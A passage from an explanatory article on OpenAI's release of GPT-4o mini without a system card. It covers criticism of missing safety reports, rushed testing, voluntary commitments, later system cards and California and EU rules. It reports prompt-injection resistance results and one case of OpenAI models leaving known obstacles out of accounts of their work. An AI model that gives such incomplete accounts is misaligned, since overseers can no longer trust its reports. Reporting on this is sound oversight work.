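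McCauley and colleagues also tested whether developers can compensate for a model's weakness by using the system message to warn it about instructions in tool output. A detailed warning raised the average score on those conflicts from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the effect varied widely by model. The same version of Grok rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2%.

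## Criticism of releasing models without a system card

Very little of the published criticism was about GPT-4o mini, apart from remarks by The Decoder and Willison on its resistance to attack. Critics objected to missing safety documents for GPT-4o in the summer of 2024, then for GPT-4.1 and o3-pro in 2025. Their objections are still relevant to GPT-4o mini because OpenAI had cited GPT-4o's testing, and promised to release GPT-4o's documents, to reassure people about the smaller model.

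### The missing scorecard for GPT-4o

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website tracking AI companies' safety commitments, complained that OpenAI was not following its own plan. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised a frequently updated scorecard showing the current level of risk in each category, before and after safeguards. When it released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, it wrote only that the model "does not score above Medium risk in any of these categories". Readers could not tell which categories were medium and which were low, and Stein-Perlman suspected that OpenAI had not decided which were which.

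Archived copies show that OpenAI added a "Risk Scorecard" section to its GPT-4o page between 24 and 26 July, about a week after the launch of GPT-4o mini, although OpenAI dated the section 8 May. The section gave a single overall rating, which was medium both before and after safeguards. The overall rating was the highest in any category, so readers could tell that at least one category was medium, but not which.

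Stein-Perlman also cited the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other companies made to the White House in July 2023. These included publishing reports on significant new models, with safety evaluations and adversarial testing results. By early August 2024, OpenAI had not explained how it evaluated GPT-4o for severe risks. Stein-Perlman was most frustrated that OpenAI took credit for applying the framework without admitting that it was behind, when an admission and a plan for catching up would probably have been enough.

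OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card five days after that complaint. Stein-Perlman welcomed it as most of what he had wanted, but thought it gave too little detail about the Preparedness tests. He wished OpenAI had released some of its hacking tasks, as Google DeepMind had done, or at least said more about where they came from. He thought the biology graph showed that GPT-4o clearly helped people with the test tasks, which OpenAI had not said. He also thought that METR and Apollo Research should have done their assessments before the release.

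OpenAI answered the main complaint about GPT-4o twelve weeks after releasing the model. It had not promised a scorecard for GPT-4o mini, so it had no equivalent deadline to meet.

### Reports of hurried testing

Days before GPT-4o mini came out, a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal reported that OpenAI had rushed some of GPT-4o's safety tests. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry the new Preparedness tests to meet a May launch date, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

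OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. A representative of its preparedness team confirmed that the evaluations took place within a single week and called the timing "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had done practice runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready. It had also agreed with company leaders in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

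The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch*, published on 12 July 2024, repeated the main points of the story and added no independent evidence.

The single week covered only the Preparedness evaluations; external red-teaming of GPT-4o ran from March to June. The haste is also unlikely to have led to a wrong decision about release. In the results OpenAI later published, GPT-4o did so poorly on the autonomy tasks and the harder hacking tasks that a few more days of testing would probably not have raised its risk rating above medium. The employees who objected had also expected the model to pass, but they were dismayed that OpenAI treated the process as an afterthought.

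Stein-Perlman thought that a short test of the final model could be acceptable if the company had tested a recent version and left a wide enough margin for improvement. Anthropic's policy at the time worked that way. OpenAI's framework seemed to rely on testing the final model, though Stein-Perlman later noted that its wording was ambiguous. Testing a recent version is also less reliable if much of the post-training is still to come.

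Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, told the Post that when companies set their own safety standards, outsiders have "no meaningful assurances that internal policies are being faithfully followed". This criticism applies more strongly to GPT-4o mini. For GPT-4o, reporters found out how long the Preparedness tests took, and OpenAI published the results. In the launch post for GPT-4o mini, OpenAI did not say how long it had tested the model or whether it had run the Preparedness tests.

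### Whether OpenAI owed a card for GPT-4o mini

OpenAI made two relevant promises in 2023, the Preparedness Framework and the White House commitments. Neither clearly required a system card for GPT-4o mini.

OpenAI said it would evaluate all its "frontier models", meaning its most capable ones, under the framework. The scorecard was meant to track the company's current level of risk, so a model weaker than GPT-4o would not have changed it. GPT-4o mini still had to meet the framework's limit for release, but OpenAI could reasonably have inferred from GPT-4o's rating that it did, and the framework did not require a separate public report on that reasoning.

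The White House commitments called for public reports, but only for generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". They listed GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan as examples of that frontier. Whether GPT-4o mini was within scope depends on what "current" means.

If the frontier moves as companies release better models, GPT-4o mini was outside the commitments. GPT-4o was already available and was more capable.

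If the frontier stayed where it was in July 2023, the White House commitments covered GPT-4o mini only if it was more powerful overall than GPT-4. OpenAI supplied some evidence that it was. The launch post cited a chat leaderboard on which GPT-4o mini had beaten "GPT-4T 01-25", apparently the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which was newer than the GPT-4 on the White House list.

Benchmark scores are mixed. GPT-4o mini scored 87.2% on the HumanEval programming test, against 67.0% for GPT-4 in OpenAI's 2023 technical report. On the MMLU exam questions, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4o mini 82.0%. The leaderboard is also a weak measure of overall power, because people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI owed a report, even on the stricter reading.

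People who favor exempting small models from system cards often argue that a small model is derived from a larger one the company has already tested. OpenAI did not say in the launch post how it made GPT-4o mini. The model shares a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and both have training data up to October 2023. These similarities suggest a close relationship, but they do not show that GPT-4o mini inherited GPT-4o's behavior.

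OpenAI also brought up the commitments itself, writing that it had assessed GPT-4o mini's safeguards "in line with our voluntary commitments". If the commitments covered the model, OpenAI should have published a report; otherwise, it was taking credit under a pledge that did not apply to the model. The phrase may also have referred only to the assessment of GPT-4o. OpenAI could have settled the matter with a sentence saying which models it had tested and why it considered that enough.

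There were good reasons to publish a short card even without a duty to do so. The commitments depended on how powerful a model was, not how many people would use it. GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-3.5 for ChatGPT's free users, and OpenAI wanted developers to build it into applications "at scale". Some harms grow with use, including false answers, which GPT-4o mini gave far more often than GPT-4o in the tests OpenAI published that September. OpenAI also planned to let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) within days. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so tests of the original would not fully cover customers' versions.

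Those September results, in the system card for o1-preview and o1-mini, are the most useful safety figures for GPT-4o mini that OpenAI published after the launch. OpenAI later prepared its *Model Card for GPT-4o* for FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services. That card covers the larger model and draws on material OpenAI had already published. It lists customer support as a use for GPT-4o, as the launch post did for GPT-4o mini, but excludes custom fine-tuning from its scope. A government buyer would therefore learn little from it about the risks of a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini.

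### GPT-4.1 and o3-pro

OpenAI released the GPT-4.1 family in April 2025 without a system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. CyberScoop contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier fine-tuned models, which it said had come with safety reports. But OpenAI had also released GPT-4o mini without a system card nine months earlier.

The security company SplxAI then tested GPT-4.1 and found it three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse, according to CyberScoop. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, and the ratio does not show how often either model failed. Still, the finding challenges the assumption that a model needs its own report only if it advances the frontier, because a model can be easier to misuse than its predecessor without being more capable of severe harm.

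The GPT-4.1 family included GPT-4.1 mini, which replaced GPT-4o mini in ChatGPT. Both models had launched without a system card.

The dispute over o3-pro in June 2025 was about a different kind of variant, a version of o3 that used more computation to answer each question. OpenAI had published a system card for o3. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argued that the term "system card" exists because the model is not the only thing that matters. The same model can do more when the system around it gives it more time or more attempts.

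Brundage accepted that OpenAI might not need to repeat every test, since the results might have been similar and the company might have had better uses for its staff's time before other launches. In that case, Brundage wrote, OpenAI should say so, because careless processes become more dangerous as models improve. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety documents in detail, wanted to see the test results themselves, because the framework depended on them and o3-pro's were presumably different from o3's.

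OpenAI came close to Brundage's standard in its system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025. GPT-5 had a "pro" setting that ran several lines of reasoning in parallel. OpenAI explained that it had not repeated most safety evaluations for this setting because the results for the ordinary reasoning version were strong proxies. It did repeat the biological tests, because the ordinary version was already near the "High" threshold and the extra computation might have pushed the pro setting over it.

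This would have been a good example for the GPT-4o mini post to follow. OpenAI could have said that GPT-4o's low scores on tests of dangerous abilities made repeating those tests unnecessary, and then given new results for refusals and jailbreaks.

OpenAI did not follow this approach for every later variant. Its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, and critics complained that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had run further tests privately.

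### Cards for cheaper models in 2026

By July 2026, OpenAI was documenting cheaper models in the same system card as its flagship. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers Sol, the flagship; Terra, a lower-cost option; and Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient. OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and none as High in AI self-improvement.

The card gives separate results for each model on several tests, including prompt injection. In the first two rows below, a higher score means better resistance, and 1 is perfect. Connectors link a model to a user's other services, and function calls let it operate external software.

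| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection through connectors | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Prompt injection through search and function calls | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |
| HealthBench Professional, a test of medical tasks for clinicians | 60.5 | 57.7 | 55.7 |

Terra resisted the harder injection attacks better than Sol but did worse on the medical test, and nobody could have inferred this from Sol's results.

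The safeguards differed too. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI described new classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. It did not list Luna among the models that had them. It also said it had adapted the safeguards to each model's abilities, which is more informative than the 2024 statement that GPT-4o mini had "the same" safeguards as GPT-4o.

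OpenAI did not run every test on its cheaper models, Terra and Luna. It used past ChatGPT conversations to predict how often a new model would break its content rules in real use, but only for Sol. It estimated, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 Sol replies would violate its harassment policy.

OpenAI continued to publish cards as it updated these models. In August it issued one for new versions of Sol and Luna, again treating both as High in the same two areas. It ran the safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings because most people used them that way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, covers an update to two next-generation models and has sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucinations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, has sections on the same subjects for GPT-6.1 Terra. An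 addendum like this is an obvious format for a smaller model because the company can refer to the main card for whatever has not changed.

In November OpenAI used the name Sol for the cheaper of two new models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as suited to the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 17 November, covers both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted ratings of Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry for both models, and High in AI self-improvement for only Astra.

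OpenAI also reported that the two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. It had changed what both would refuse after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for reporting this plainly, but doubted that its precautions against AI self-improvement would be enough when they mattered most.

The change since 2024 does not necessarily mean that OpenAI has become more open about low-risk models. OpenAI's cheaper 2026 models are capable of contributing to severe harm by its measure, but GPT-4o mini almost certainly was not. A better comparison would be a new model that OpenAI rates below High in every category.

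### Present legal duties

California and the European Union have since adopted rules on safety reports for AI models. Both base their main thresholds on the amount of computation used in training, which OpenAI has not published for GPT-4o mini.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used to fine-tune or otherwise materially change an earlier model. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also use the report to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a system card.

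GPT-4o mini would probably not need such a report. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of California's threshold, and GPT-4o mini is a much smaller and cheaper model. The answer could be less clear for a small model made today. If a developer made it by modifying a very large model, the large model's training would count toward the total. If the developer trained it from scratch on a large model's answers, it is unclear from the definition whether the computation used to generate those answers would count.

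The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The code is voluntary but is a recognized way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories must publish a summary of the report only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

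A company whose model is below that threshold must still keep technical documentation for the AI Office and give information to developers who build on the model, but it does not have to publish its safety results. GPT-4o mini could be above or below the threshold. Even if it is above, EU law would not guarantee the public a document as detailed as the GPT-4o system card.
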